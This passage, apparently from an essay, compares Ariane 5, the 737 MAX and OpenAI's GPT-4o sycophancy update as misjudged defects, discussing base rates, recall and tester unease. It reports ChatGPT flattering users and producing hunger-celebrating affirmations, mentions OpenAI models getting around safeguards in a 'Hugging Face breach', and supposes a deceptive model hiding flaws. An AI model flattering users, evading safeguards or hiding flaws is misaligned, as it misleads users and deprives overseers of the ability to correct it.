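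It is unclear whether the update caused serious harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. Because the user was pretending, this is evidence of what the model would write but not of actual harm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode was prompted by a New York Times article about chatbot conversations that had sent users "spiraling". Such accounts can be serious, but they don't establish that this update was the cause. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of how many ChatGPT users have psychological risk factors, but it doesn't show that flattery was responsible.

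OpenAI responded by promising to start treating false statements, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the trial had gone well and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates early.

The software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. The account is unusually frank, but OpenAI was investigating itself. The crash investigators could examine flight recorders and Boeing's documents, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could check how strongly the testers had objected.

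### Wrong class, shared cause and recall

| | Ariane 5 | 737 MAX | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier judgement | The error could not happen | Major | Not a reason to stop a launch |
| What had changed since | A faster-moving rocket | Four times as much authority for MCAS | A new reward signal, and more users seeking personal advice |
| Safeguard affected by the same cause | The identical backup unit | The pilots | The user trial |
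| Chance to recall | None during the flight | More than four months between the crashes | Complete in about five days |
| Known harm | Loss of the rocket and its payload | 346 deaths | Uncertain |

Only Boeing's mistake was strictly about severity. Ariane's developers misjudged how likely the error was, and OpenAI had no category for the flaw. A better severity scale would therefore have helped with at most one or two of these cases.

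Each judgement was also more reasonable when the designers first made it. The unprotected number was safe on Ariane 4, and a false activation of MCAS would have been easier to survive when it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. OpenAI says that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous even if the model had stayed the same. Designers therefore need to repeat a severity rating when conditions change. They also need to re-examine the assumptions behind it, which Boeing failed to do when it repeated its rating in 2016 but kept its old assumptions about pilots.

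The alignment flaw was the easiest of the three to reverse. Every copy of the model shared it, but OpenAI controlled all the copies and could restore the previous version, which it had kept. An airline can't restore a crashed aircraft that way. Even so, restoring the older model could not undo the effects of any advice that users had already followed. The flaw was also easy to notice, since millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model hid its flattery from testers, and none of the three systems was trying to get around its safeguards, as OpenAI's models later did in the Hugging Face breach. A model capable of strategic deception might hide a flaw, leaving its developer with no reason to restore the older version until much later.

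### Why tolerated defects leave no inquiry

These cases are famous because they went wrong, and anyone looking for badly classified defects would probably choose them. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", but those do not lead to inquiries. The same unprotected conversion flew on Ariane 4 without causing a failure, and if Ariane 5 had used different guidance software, the decision to leave the conversion unprotected might still seem sensible.

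We therefore can't estimate from case reports how often designers misjudge defects. Suppose engineers accept 10,000 defects as tolerable and three of those defects cause disasters. The engineers misjudged 0.03% of the defects. If they had accepted only 100, with the same three disasters, they would have misjudged 3%, but the three inquiry reports would be identical.

The same problem affects the lessons that people draw from them. Testers' unease is a good reason to block an update only if they seldom feel uneasy about good ones, even if it seems obvious after the GPT-4o update that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about all 5 and also about 38 of the 95 good ones. Blocking every update that made testers uneasy would then stop 38 good updates along with the 5 bad ones. If testers felt uneasy about only two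 good updates, the same rule would be well worth adopting. OpenAI's account of one bad launch fits both possibilities, because it doesn't include how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well.

Records of harmless failures can fill part of this gap. KNKT obtained Boeing's list of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stall warning shook the control column, 27 of them on 737s. Most crews returned to the airport, and a few continued to their destination. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor was apparently a tolerable defect on the 737 until Boeing connected the sensor to MCAS. KNKT argued that these incidents should have led Boeing to foresee and assess such failures.

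One flight on the list was the Lion Air flight from Bali, the day before the first crash. Under Indonesian rules it was a serious incident that required an investigation. But the captain's report left out the most alarming details, and the manager on duty treated the incident as an everyday technical problem. If the next crew had also found the cut-off switches in time, MCAS might have stayed in service with its Major rating, and there might have been no inquiry to reveal that the rating was wrong.

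A single case can still refute a general claim, as the loss of Ariane 5 refutes the claim that an identical backup protects against a design fault. To find out how often designers misclassify defects, researchers would have to list a company's accepted defects before anyone knew the outcomes, then follow all of them, including those that never caused trouble.
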